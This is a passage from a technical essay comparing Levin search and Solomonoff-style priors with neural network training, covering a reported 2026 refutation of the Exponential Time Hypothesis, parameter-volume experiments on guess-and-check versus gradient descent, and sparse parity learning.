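No algorithm can compute either speed prior in polynomial time on every sequence, even approximately. The proof adapts Putnam's construction. If a polynomial-time approximation existed, one could use it to generate, also in polynomial time, a sequence that it predicts wrongly at every step. This contradicts the bound, which allows only a slowly growing number of mistakes on such a sequence. A predictor that learns every quickly computable pattern must therefore take longer to compute than the patterns it learns. Schmidhuber's version does better on simple data, where it takes only polynomial time.

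### Constants that only move

Hutter gave AIXI a time limit in a similar way. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* describes a limited agent that considers all programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps per action. For each action, the agent runs all 2^l programs and uses the best output, a method that *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls a "best vote". Each action therefore takes about 2^l · t steps. With 100-bit programs that take a microsecond each, a single action would take about 40 quadrillion years. Before it can act, the agent also has to spend a long time searching for proofs that the programs' estimates of their own future reward aren't too high.

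Hutter later found an algorithm that seems to avoid the exponential factor. It needs a formal specification of the problem and divides its time among three processes. The first gets 10% and goes through all possible proofs, looking for any that show a program to be correct and to finish within a stated time. The second, also with 10%, calculates those time limits for the input at hand. The third gets 80% and runs whichever proven program has the lowest limit so far. For any program p with a provable time limit t_p, the whole procedure takes at most

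5 · t_p + d · (time to calculate t_p) + c

steps. On large enough inputs it is therefore only about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, whenever its time limit is quick to calculate. If a much faster way to multiply matrices exists and has a proof, this algorithm already exploits it, though no one has discovered it.

The exponential factor is now in c and d. The constant c grows roughly as 2 to the power of the proof's length, so for a proof of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, it exceeds 10^300 steps. Hutter calls the constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about statements that hide constants. The warning also applies to Levin's bound. Its factor 2^ℓ is a constant because it does not depend on the size of the input, but it is about 10^301 for a 1,000-bit solver.

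### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Levin's search uses only whether each answer passes the check. A method that also examines how the checker works might avoid trying everything, and computer scientists study this possibility with a problem called 3-SAT. The input is a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Each condition involves three of the variables and holds if at least one of them has the required value. The task is to decide whether any setting of the variables meets all the conditions. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

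In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows as n · log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another such algorithm. An internal Claude model found its core with no human input while writing 14 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Both algorithms also count the solutions, and both results have computer-checked proofs. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had posted an elementary 18-page proof by late November.

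Many arguments that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, which falls with it. Fortnow lists several:

- In a network of n points, finding the largest group in which every point connects to every other was supposed to take time exponential in n.
- For a group of fixed size k, checking every possible group was supposed to be essentially the best method.
- Finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list was supposed to take nearly as long as comparing every pair.

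All three statements may still be true, but these arguments no longer support them.

To use the new algorithm on Levin's problem, we would have to translate the question "does some program of ℓ bits produce this answer within t steps?" into 3-SAT. The standard translation needs variables for the program's bits and for the computer's state at every step, so it has at least t variables. For a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps, Levin's search takes about 2^120 steps, while the 3-SAT version has at least a million variables. Even without the hidden constants and the log log term, dividing a million by √(log₂ 1,000,000) gives an exponent of more than 220,000, so plain enumeration is far faster.

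The same growth in translation prevents the algorithm from helping with other well-known problems. Fortnow notes that it offers nothing new for finding the shortest route through many cities. He also cites a version of the result that applies directly to any computation that guesses an answer and checks it, taking T steps in total. The exponent in its running time is still nearly proportional to T, so it can beat enumeration only if checking a guess takes little longer than reading it.

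The hypothesis also concerned how running time grows with the size of the input, whereas Levin's factor depends on the length of the solver. Levin's search was already the kind of method the hypothesis ruled out, at least for 3-SAT problems that have a solution, because it runs every program, including the new algorithm with a few extra lines to extract a solution, and is slower than that program only by a constant factor. But neither method is practical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm still tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

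If every problem with quickly checkable answers could also be solved quickly, Levin's factor would disappear, because finding an ℓ-bit program that runs in t steps would take time polynomial in ℓ and t. Whether this is possible is the P versus NP question, which remains open.

### Why training isn't enumeration

Neural networks cannot be learning by blind enumeration of programs, because each extra bit of program length doubles the compute the search needs. A large modern training run uses about 10^26 operations. With that many operations, Levin's search could not reach a program longer than 86 bits. Three unrelated ten-digit telephone numbers contain about 100 bits, so the search could not find a program that contains them. Language models memorise far more than that, and they also learn the grammar of many languages.

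Gradient descent can do this because it gets much more information than a pass or a fail. Suppose a learner has to find the 30 digits of those three numbers. If the checker responds only when all 30 are right, the search could take up to 10^30 attempts. If it also reports which digits are right, ten attempts are enough, starting with all zeros, then all ones, and so on. The training error gives a network similar partial credit, and the gradient shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error.

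In some problems, partial progress does not reduce the error. In the first section's puzzle about the lamp and the switches, a learner who has identified all but one of the relevant switches still predicts no better than chance. Gradient descent therefore has its enormous advantage only where intermediate steps reduce the error, and it has no guarantee like Levin's.

This rules out the assumption that doubling training compute doubles the number of programs tested. It doesn't refute the approximation claim, because a network could find the sort of short program that an ideal search would favour without going through the alternatives.

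A training procedure is a program, so Levin's search would eventually run it. Achille and Soatto point out that a general solver can first search for a better solver and then use it, and that the compute this takes depends on how improbable the better solver is. If a training procedure takes 2,000 bits to write down, finding it by blind search multiplies the compute needed by about 10^602, which is equivalent to about 75 successive increases of a hundred million times each. Researchers avoid this search by writing the procedure themselves.

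### What learning saves

Achille and Soatto apply Levin's and Solomonoff's reasoning to language models that work through a problem step by step. Such a model writes a chain of tokens, and each chain h has a length T(h) and a probability ν(h). They measure the cost of reaching an answer by its "proper time",

τ = T(h) / ν(h),

taken for the chain that makes this ratio smallest. The division by probability prevents lucky guesses from looking like speed. To find an unknown n-bit string, a machine can try all 2^n possibilities. Another machine might guess the first k bits at random and try only the 2^(n−k) ways of completing them. Its successful runs are shorter, but they occur with probability 2^(−k), so the proper time is 2^n in both cases.

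A search that always extends the partial chain with the lowest ratio of length to probability finds the answer after about τ extensions. Generating whole chains at random until one succeeds can take much longer, because a few improbable chains may be so long that the average time is infinite. A system that tries one chain at a time should choose chains in proportion to ν(h)/T(h), which is closely related to the speed prior.

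Training on data D changes the probability of the successful chain from ν(h) to ν(h | D). The length of that chain stays the same, so the proper time falls by the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits by which the data shorten the description of the solution. For an ideal learner, it equals the algorithmic mutual information between them:

log₂(speed-up) = I(h : D).

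A hint with ten relevant bits therefore makes the search 1,024 times faster. A prompt that states the whole solution removes the need to search, leaving only the time it takes to write the solution down.

Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the result follows from a line of algebra if we accept proper time as the measure of how much compute a search takes. The result applies only where a reliable checker exists, and it leaves out one benefit of learning. Training can make the original chain more probable, but it may also reveal a shorter one. Within those limits, one bit of relevant information is equivalent to one doubling of compute.

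### How much there is to learn

Suppose past and future problems come independently from the same source q. Past solutions can then help with a new problem only through what they reveal about q, and they can't reveal more than its full description. Hence

log₂(speed-up) ≤ K(q).

If 40 bits are enough to describe the source of the problems, no amount of data can make the search more than about a trillion times faster. Solomonoff's universal prior is an extreme case because it can be defined in a few lines. If a world drew its problems from that prior, there would be almost nothing to learn from past solutions. The chance that a million of them share more than 40 bits of information with the next one would be on the order of one in a million.

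A learner can gain more from a complex source than from a simple one, even though simplicity makes learning easier. A simple source is easy to learn because there is little to learn from it, and a learner who has mastered it gains nothing from more examples. Complexity alone isn't enough, though, because the same facts also have to come up again. If every problem depended on new random facts, earlier solutions would be useless however complex the source was.

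Achille and Soatto use a simple model of text to show how this could happen. Coin flips first settle an infinite list of facts. Each sentence then mentions one of them. The facts' frequencies follow a power law, so a few come up constantly and most come up very rarely. The number of different facts in a text of n tokens grows as n^β, for some β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.8, a text ten times as long contains about 6.3 times as many different facts.

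In such a world, the information shared by two successive stretches of n tokens also grows as n^β. This relationship is called Hilberg's law, and measurements on natural language put β at about 0.8. Achille and Soatto extend it to stretches of different lengths, n for training and m for the solution:

I = n^β + m^β − (n + m)^β.

When the training text is much longer than the solution, (n + m)^β is close to n^β + β · m / n^(1−β). The solution's length m is T, so

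log₂(speed-up) ≈ T^β − β · T / n^(1−β),

up to a constant factor. The first term is the most that training could ever save, and it increases with the length of the solution. The second term is the part of the saving that a learner has not yet achieved, and it shrinks slowly as the data grow.

For a solution of 10,000 tokens, the first term is about 1,585. Training on 100,000 tokens saves roughly half of that, and saving 90% of it takes about 330 million tokens. Achille and Soatto suggest in an example that 100,000 tokens should suffice, but they raise the solution's length to the power 1.25 (1/β). Under their rule, the exponent should be 5 (1/(1−β)), which gives 10^20 tokens for a nearly complete saving. They do say that 100,000 is a clear underestimate for a model trained from scratch, because such a model must usually see a fact several times before it can identify it as useful.

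They regard the formula as a strong theoretical justification for the power laws that researchers have measured in reasoning models, but the support is weaker than that because the derivation assumes a power law in the data. The formula does explain why returns to training need not stop at a fixed ceiling, although they would if a short program generated the world's problems.

### Success without learning

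Conversely, if an untrained search would take τ steps and the time limit is T, the system must learn at least log₂ τ − log₂ T bits to finish in time. If τ is 2^100, the system needs at least 60 bits of relevant information with a limit of 2^40 steps, 20 bits with a limit of 2^80, and none with a limit of 2^100. Allowing more time reduces how much the system must learn, which is how the savant from the first section comes about.

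Achille and Soatto warn that as models and their time limits grow, test scores could stay at the maximum while the amount learned falls to zero. They recommend subtracting a penalty for time from the reward during training. Their warning applies mainly to short solutions, because each doubling of the time limit replaces only one bit of learning. Raising the limit from 10^18 to 10^26 steps replaces about 27 bits, which matters little if the solution depends on thousands of bits.

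In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, defined intelligence in terms of a different kind of efficiency, which is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the experience it needs. A system gets more credit for tasks that differ more from what it has met before. If two players reach the same level at an unfamiliar game, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent, provided it did not start with more relevant knowledge.

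Chollet's definition and Achille and Soatto's both penalise a savant that submits billions of guesses to a checker, since each response counts as experience under the first and each guess takes time under the second. But the definitions differ on a machine that receives three examples and then internally tests 10^26 programs against them. The machine can score highly under Chollet's definition because it has used very little experience, but it scores badly under Achille and Soatto's because it needed so much computation. With unlimited compute, Solomonoff's predictor would come close to the best possible use of data, so more search can increase efficiency in Chollet's sense.

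The amount of search a machine does is a poor definition of intelligence. It would rank a machine that blindly performs 10^26 operations above one that performs 10^18 and has learned to describe a 200-bit solution in 35 bits. If the solution takes a million steps to run, the second machine finds it, while the first would need about 10^66 operations. Success per unit of compute ranks the two correctly, but it is useful only when measured over a wide range of tasks that includes hard ones. On arithmetic tasks alone, a pocket calculator would score well because it solves them with very few operations, even though it can do nothing else.

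Volume and efficiency are also hard to separate in a trained model, because much of its efficiency came from earlier computation. A developer trains the model once, and every later search benefits from the bits it learned. If more training compute reliably produces more of those bits, the compute claim could be right even though volume is the wrong definition. Levin's bound gives the value of each bit in doublings of compute, but it doesn't settle this question because it doesn't give the number of bits that gradient descent learns from a given amount of training.

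## Trained networks compared with randomly sampled ones

Bushnaq argues that gradient descent tends to arrive at the programs Solomonoff induction would favour, even though it doesn't go through programs one by one. He starts from another way of writing Solomonoff's prior, in which every string of exactly 100 bits is equally likely and the computer ignores any bits after the end of a program. A 30-bit program then takes up 2^70 strings, one for each way of filling the unused bits, and a 50-bit program takes up 2^50, so the shorter program is about a million times more common. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss the same idea for neural networks, where weights that can vary without changing the output take the place of the unused bits.

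### Two functions in one network

Suppose a network has ten inputs, ten intermediate units and one output. Each intermediate unit multiplies the inputs by its own ten weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function that maps zero to zero. The network then multiplies the units' values by ten more weights and adds them, and the sign of this total determines whether the output is yes or no. Each of the 110 weights can take four values, one of which is zero.

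Function A needs only one unit, and function B needs two. To compute A, we can copy its 11 weights into one unit and set the output weights of the other nine units to zero. This fixes 20 weights. The other 90 can each take any of four values, because they belong to units that no longer affect the output. B fixes 30 weights and leaves 80 free, so A has 4^10, or about a million, times as many settings as B. A's unit can go in any of ten positions and B's two units in 90 arrangements, which reduces the ratio to about 117,000. These are minimum counts, since other settings may compute the same functions. If both functions fit the data, a random setting that fits is still far more likely to compute A.

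For a learner that applies Bayes' rule to the weights, *From SLT to AIT* turns this kind of count into a bound on prediction loss. Take any weight setting w, and find the share of all settings whose predictions match those of w to within ε bits on every possible input. C(w, ε) is the number of times one must halve the whole space to get down to that share. After n examples,

learner's total loss ≤ total loss of w + n·ε + C(w, ε).

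C has the same role as program length in Solomonoff's bound. If the matching settings make up 2^(−1,000) of the space, the learner loses at most 1,000 bits more than w, plus the tolerance. The bound also covers new kinds of input, such as indoor pictures after training on outdoor ones, because the match must hold on every input.

But C depends on the network's design, and it isn't guaranteed to be small for functions with short programs. The essay's author doubts, for instance, that equal weight on all polynomials would act like equal weight on programs. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can imitate any program that runs in limited time and memory. The author expected this to be enough to prove that they share the bias, but hasn't found a proof.

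### How volume shrinks with tolerance

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant parameters, describes the same trade-off between fit and volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, set out its central quantity. Start from a solution and let V(c) be the volume of the nearby settings whose loss is at most c higher. As c becomes small,

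V(c) ∝ c^λ,

where λ is the learning coefficient. Halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, so a solution with a small λ keeps more of its volume. If every one of N weights matters separately, λ is N/2. Redundant weights lower it.

A Bayesian learner prefers the region of settings with the lowest free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the weight the region has after n examples. With a tolerance of about 1/n, the volume contributes λ ln n, and the free energy is approximately

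F = n·L + λ ln n,

where L is the region's average loss per example, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.02 and a λ of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 0.01 and a λ of 100. After 1,000 examples, their free energies are 89 and 701, so the learner gives far more weight to the simple solution despite its worse fit. The order reverses at about 104,000 examples, because the penalty for poor fit grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm.

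### Narrow networks inside wide ones

The procedure called guess and check draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the training data and starts again until it finds a setting that fits every example. It therefore picks functions in proportion to their parameter volume. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that it generalizes if a random setting has a probability p of computing the true function and the number of examples is at least

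(−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The error rate on new cases is then below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof uses the fact that the procedure needs at most about 1/p guesses, so it is in effect choosing from a list of 1/p functions fixed before anyone saw the data. The number of examples needed for this guarantee grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

In the ten-unit network, p is at least 4^(−20) for function A, so about 390 examples are enough for 95% confidence that the error rate is below 10%. Function B needs about 530. The number of guesses is much larger, up to about a trillion for A and a million times that for B. A large parameter volume therefore keeps the number of examples needed modest, but the search can still take an enormous amount of computation.

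Buzaglo and colleagues then asked what happens if a narrow network could produce all the correct answers but the learner uses a much wider one. The width of a layer is its number of units, and the depth of a network is its number of layers. If every unit also has a weight that scales its whole output, then

−ln p ≤ Σ (d*ₗ · d*ₗ₋₁ + 2dₗ) · ln Q,

where d* stands for the widths of the narrow network, d for those of the wide one, and Q for the number of values a weight can take. The sum runs over the layers. With widths of 10 and 1,000, a typical layer adds 100 + 2,000 to the sum, although the wide network has a million weights there. The scaling weights matter because setting one of them to zero switches off a whole unit.

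Buzaglo and colleagues also estimated how narrow the inner network would have to be for the bound to explain real results. ResNet-18, an image classifier, misclassifies about 30% of the photographs in ImageNet. The bound would explain that error rate if a network with an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 weights could label every photograph correctly. Nobody knows whether such a network exists, and ordinary training might not find it if it did.

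The main theorem assumes that weights are limited to a fixed list of values and that training labels contain no errors. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes both restrictions for networks of any depth. If a network of width w and depth d approximates the true function, random settings of a network of width W and depth D that fit n clean examples have an error rate of at most roughly w·d·W·D/n, ignoring logarithms. Doubling W doubles this limit but roughly quadruples the number of weights. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the limit becomes approximately that share times W, for networks whose depth grows suitably with the data. For a network 100 units wide, this limit is informative only if fewer than about 1% of the labels are wrong.

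### Random networks and simple functions

The theorems cover a procedure that nobody can run on a large problem, so researchers have compared it with gradient descent on small ones. In 2018, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for networks that compute yes-or-no functions of seven bits. They couldn't use Kolmogorov complexity, so they measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten the list of its answers. The probability of drawing a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose. A 2021 study by Chris Mingard and colleagues found that, across many data sets and network designs, training produces each function with roughly the same probability as random sampling does. Some of the study's calculations relied on approximations that are exact only for infinitely wide networks.

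Neither study could vary the preference for simplicity, so some other property of networks might have been responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, weakened the preference by widening the spread of the random weights. They used networks with ten layers of 40 units, whose units apply a fixed curve called tanh. With this curve, a wider spread makes random networks compute more complex functions. The researchers drew 100 million random settings of the weights to estimate the probabilities. They also trained networks from 1,000 starting points on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64.

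About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 answers, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining answers. Networks with a narrow spread of weights did well when the true function was simple. Networks with eight times that spread did much worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. Both kinds of network did badly on very complex functions.

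A strong preference for simplicity can still be too weak, because the number of functions doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, every level of complexity has about the same total probability, and the fit to the data can determine which functions are favoured. If the probability falls more slowly, complex functions have more total probability because there are more of them. Mingard and colleagues found nearly equal totals for the narrow spread and much higher totals for complex functions for the wide one. The final version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes the growth in number and the fall in probability as cancelling exactly.

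Changing the spread also changes where gradient descent starts, so worse results from a wide spread don't by themselves show that volume is the cause. Mingard and colleagues found better evidence by predicting how complex the trained networks' functions would be. They multiplied the probability of each level of complexity in random networks by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training data. The predictions closely matched the results of training for several true functions and amounts of data. For images, they could only check for a similar pattern. A wider spread again led to worse generalization on 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs.

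### Guess and check against gradient descent

In 2023, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues published tests of guess and check on small image tasks. They gave each weight a random value between −1 and 1. At similar loss, after an adjustment for the size of the weights, the random networks did about as well on new images as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a few examples at a time. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions take up much more volume in the space of possible weights than bad ones, and that SGD's own bias toward certain solutions is secondary. Researchers call this the volume hypothesis.

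*Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the result to how networks turn weights into functions. The findings held with a different measure of loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no bias toward simple functions.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that correctly classified all 16 pictures in a set of handwritten zeros and sevens. The networks used LeNet, an early design for recognising images. With Chiang's starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new pictures, compared with 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check hardly changed.

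In this kind of network, multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten makes the outputs ten times larger but doesn't change the classifications, so it has no effect on guess and check, though it does affect training. Chiang's starting weights were so large that a network's loss was very low as soon as it classified the training pictures correctly. The gradient then almost vanished, and training effectively stopped. With smaller starting weights, SGD kept adjusting the network and left a wider margin between the two classes.

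Peleg and Hein concluded that functions as good as those SGD finds occupy only a small part of the parameter space that fits the training data. But the random networks' 82.8% accuracy is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so the architecture contributes a great deal on this task even without training.

### Larger training sets

Each extra example makes a random network less likely to fit them all, so Peleg and Hein could use at most 32. A classifier that flipped coins would need about four billion attempts to get all 32 yes-or-no answers right.

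The Wang–Landau method, which comes from physics, can estimate volumes too small to measure by random sampling. It moves through the possible settings of a network by changing a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of the volume of each combination of training and test accuracy. It always accepts a move to a combination with a smaller estimated volume, but only sometimes accepts a move to a larger one. After each step it raises the estimate for the current combination. When it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates reflect their true relative volumes. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied the method to a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. Among settings with no training errors, the test accuracy with the largest volume was very high, and adding layers raised it further.

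Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that later experiments on larger data sets also favoured the hypothesis. Yang and colleagues (2026) used a related method and found that in many tasks the most common kind of network with a low training loss generalised at least as well as a carefully trained one. In one of their examples, the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) tested networks that had learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise noisy data. Networks sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, fell to about 75%.

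Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained why Yang's results differed from Peleg and Hein's. They trained three image networks on up to 600 pictures from ten classes, using handwritten digits from MNIST and clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Each network had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The largest estimate took 645 hours of computing. The table shows how many percentage points higher test accuracy was for networks trained with gradient descent than for the most common kind of random network that fit all the training pictures.

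| Pictures and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 |

The advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the number of examples increases, although it grows between 300 and 600 examples for the deeper network on MNIST. With SGD on small batches, the advantage grows slightly over that range in three of the six cases, but by less than the variation between training runs.

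Whether training loses its advantage on MNIST as examples are added depends on how one measures the advantage. For the base network, the randomly sampled network makes 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. This error ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST but falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST.

A shrinking gap also doesn't show that gradient descent chooses solutions by volume. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem implies that, among networks that fit the training data, the share of bad ones falls exponentially with more examples, at least when the true function has a reasonable volume. With enough data, then, almost any method that fits will do well. Stronger evidence that volume matters is how well random networks perform. With 600 digits, randomly sampled base networks reach 75.0% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for trained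 ones and 10% for guessing.

### Width and depth

The experiments gave conflicting results on the effects of network width and depth. Peleg and Hein found that extra width helped SGD but not random sampling, and that extra depth hurt both. Pakman and colleagues found that wider networks generally did better under random sampling, and that depth had mixed effects.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies the question in a setting simple enough for proofs. The learner must reconstruct a hidden table of numbers from measurements, each a weighted sum of the table's entries. The network forms its answer by multiplying several tables of weights, in some versions with a fixed nonlinear function applied between the multiplications. The hidden table has a low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of the same few rows.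 If the rank is one, every row is a multiple of a single row.

Their width theorem shows that, for a fixed training tolerance and certain types of curve, guess and check gets worse as the network becomes wider, until it does no better than a random network that ignores the data. In a very wide network, the entries of a random answer behave like independent draws from a bell curve, so if the hidden table has 25 entries, fitting 15 measurements gives no information about the ten remaining independent ones. Researchers had already proved that gradient descent finds the right table in some of these cases, whatever the width. Together, the two results give the first proven cases in which gradient descent generalizes better than guess and check.

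Depth has the opposite effect to width. When many random tables are multiplied together and rescaled, the product is usually close to rank one. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check therefore finds a hidden rank-one table, with a chance of failure that falls in proportion to one over the depth. The theorem assumes no curve between the multiplications and a hidden table of the form that deep networks favour, so it doesn't show that depth helps in general. In experiments with five-by-five tables, guess and check got worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent did well throughout, though somewhat less well with one type of curve.

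The width theorem is compatible with Buzaglo and colleagues' result, because their bound also requires more data as the network becomes wider. With a fixed number of examples, the bound guarantees nothing once the network is wide enough. Their weights can also be exactly zero, which lets a random setting switch off surplus units, whereas a weight drawn from a bell curve is almost never exactly zero.

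### The volume around a trained language model

Scherlis and Belrose estimated volumes for networks far too large for guess and check. Starting from a trained network's weights, their method moves in many random directions and measures how far it can go before the network's predictions change noticeably. It favours directions in which the predictions change slowly, because a few directions in which it can go very far can account for most of the volume.

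Pythia 31M is a language model with about 31 million weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that a network drawn at random from its starting distribution would lie near the trained weights and make almost the same predictions. Their estimate is about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits. The true chance of drawing an equivalent network is probably higher, because the method usually underestimates the volume of the region around the trained weights and leaves out distant weight settings that compute the same function.

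They also trained an image network with 3.4 million weights and a "poisoned" copy, whose training rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of pictures. Both fit the ordinary training data, but the poisoned copy generalized worse and ended with a smaller volume. Its volume was larger for much of training but fell below the other network's after about 30,000 steps, when the two also began to differ sharply in how well they generalized.

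This supports a link between small volume and poor generalization, though only in a comparison with a network that researchers had deliberately spoiled. Scherlis and Belrose think it unlikely that training real networks samples exactly in proportion to volume. They prefer the weaker claim that training ends up in each broad region of good solutions about as often as the region's volume would suggest. They haven't tested this claim, because they measured the volume of regions but not how often training reaches them. They propose measuring the volume of the starting points that lead to a given result, which would test the claim directly.

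### What gradient descent can reach

Vaintrob objected to Bushnaq that gradient descent needs a path of small improvements to reach a solution. This objection applies however much volume the solution has. The lamp puzzle from the first section, which computer scientists call parity, is the proven case where no such path leads to the most compact solution. Vaintrob pointed out that a network with some ability in language and logic could still solve the puzzle by a longer route, but its solution would be less compact.

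He also gave an example in which training succeeds but doesn't find the most compact solution. When networks learn the rules for combining elements of certain algebraic structures, they seem to build many small circuits and add up the results. Each circuit maps the inputs into a smaller structure and combines them there, but on its own it does only slightly better than chance. This solution may use more weights than necessary, but training can find and improve each circuit separately.

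Kaarel made a similar point about evolution. The wheel is a simple idea that people invented by thinking, but it has been hard for evolution to produce through small changes. He added that gradient descent probably can't find most mathematical concepts for the same reason, although a system it produces might invent them.

Bushnaq conceded Vaintrob's point, but he replied to Kaarel that small steps can lead far if each result changes what the learner tries next. Someone designing a car might first imagine a world where wheels turn without an engine, find a design that works there, and use it as the starting point for a real car. The learner might develop rules for choosing such simplified problems from experience, beginning with memories of what had worked before. This is a plausible account of how a capable system could escape the limits of local search, but it doesn't explain why an untrained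 network would reach the simple function.

Kaarel later wrote that he had no good evidence either way on whether random networks that fit the data generalize as well as trained ones. Experiments partly answer this question, since they found that random networks usually generalize worse with up to a few hundred examples. This result also weakens Bushnaq's account. If gradient descent were only a way to sample by volume with less compute, trained networks should not generalize consistently better than randomly sampled ones.

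### Training compute is not a count of guesses

If training worked by guess and check, its compute would literally be search volume. More compute would help only until the search found a network that fit the training data. Any fitting network found later would be another draw from the same set and, on average, would predict no better. After that, ten times the compute would improve predictions only if the learner also had more data or a different architecture.

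Gradient descent doesn't follow this pattern. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD made 480 updates to learn 16 pictures, while a coin-flipping classifier would need about 65,000 attempts to get them all right. The trained networks also generalized better than the random ones, and they kept improving after classifying every training picture correctly. For Pythia 31M, guess and check might need around 10^360,000,000 attempts, whereas even the largest training runs use about 10^26 operations.

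The comparison with Levin's search showed that training compute is not a count of hypotheses tested. Parameter volume can't be used to convert one into the other either, because it gives the probability that randomly chosen parameters compute a function but not the number of steps training needs to reach that function.

The compute claim must therefore rest on what developers use the compute for, such as wider networks, more examples or longer training. These don't all help in the same way. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, extra width improved the trained networks but not the random ones, so the gain came from what gradient descent did with the additional weights. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, extra examples raised the accuracy of both kinds of network, but raised it more for the random ones.

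## Learning hidden rules when the number of candidates is known

Nobody can count the rules that a network might learn from photographs or text, so it is hard to say how large a search its training replaces. The lamp puzzle from the first section, the proven case behind Vaintrob's objection, has a known number of candidate rules. Computer scientists call this puzzle sparse parity. The lamp is connected to k of the n switches and lights when an odd number of those k are on (the exclusive-or of their settings). Each example gives a random setting of all n switches and a label for whether the lamp is lit. The learner has to work out which switches are connected.

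### Many candidates, few examples

With 50 switches, there are 19,600 possible sets of three and 15,890,700 possible sets of six. A wrong set predicts the lamp correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the wrong sets that remain. After 24 examples, about one wrong set of six survives on average. After 34 examples, the chance that any of them survives is below one in a thousand.

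A few dozen examples are therefore enough to determine the answer, but it is hard to find because a partly correct answer predicts the lamp no better than chance. If a learner has identified five of the six switches, the sixth is still on half the time and reverses the lamp whenever it is on. Checking every set of six still works, but with a seventh connected switch there would be about 100 million sets to check.

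### Solving equations instead of searching

Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, avoids the search. Each switch is assigned an unknown that is 1 if the switch is connected and 0 if it isn't. Each example provides one equation, in which the unknowns for the switches that are on add up to an odd number if the lamp is lit and an even number if it is dark.

Suppose a lamp has three switches, a, b and c. It is lit when only a and b are on, lit when only b and c are on, and dark when all three are on. Turning on c when a and b are already on puts the lamp out, so c is connected. Then b can't be connected, because b and c together light the lamp, and a must be connected, because a and b together light it.

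With 50 switches, 60 random examples determine the answer more than 99.9% of the time, and solving the equations by elimination takes on the order of 50³, or 125,000, simple steps. The number of connected switches makes no difference. If 25 are connected, there are 126 trillion candidate sets, but elimination takes no longer because it doesn't check them one by one.

However, wrong labels easily break this method. If 10% of the labels are wrong, 50 equations are all correct only about 0.5% of the time, and combining equations spreads the errors. Researchers widely believe that when a constant share of labels is wrong, no method does much better than trying every candidate set, as Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) note in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*.

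### Why gradient descent gets almost no signal

Elimination compares individual examples, whereas gradient descent averages over them, which hides the pattern. Theorists study this limitation with the statistical query model, in which a learner can only ask for the average of some quantity over the data and gets an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ.

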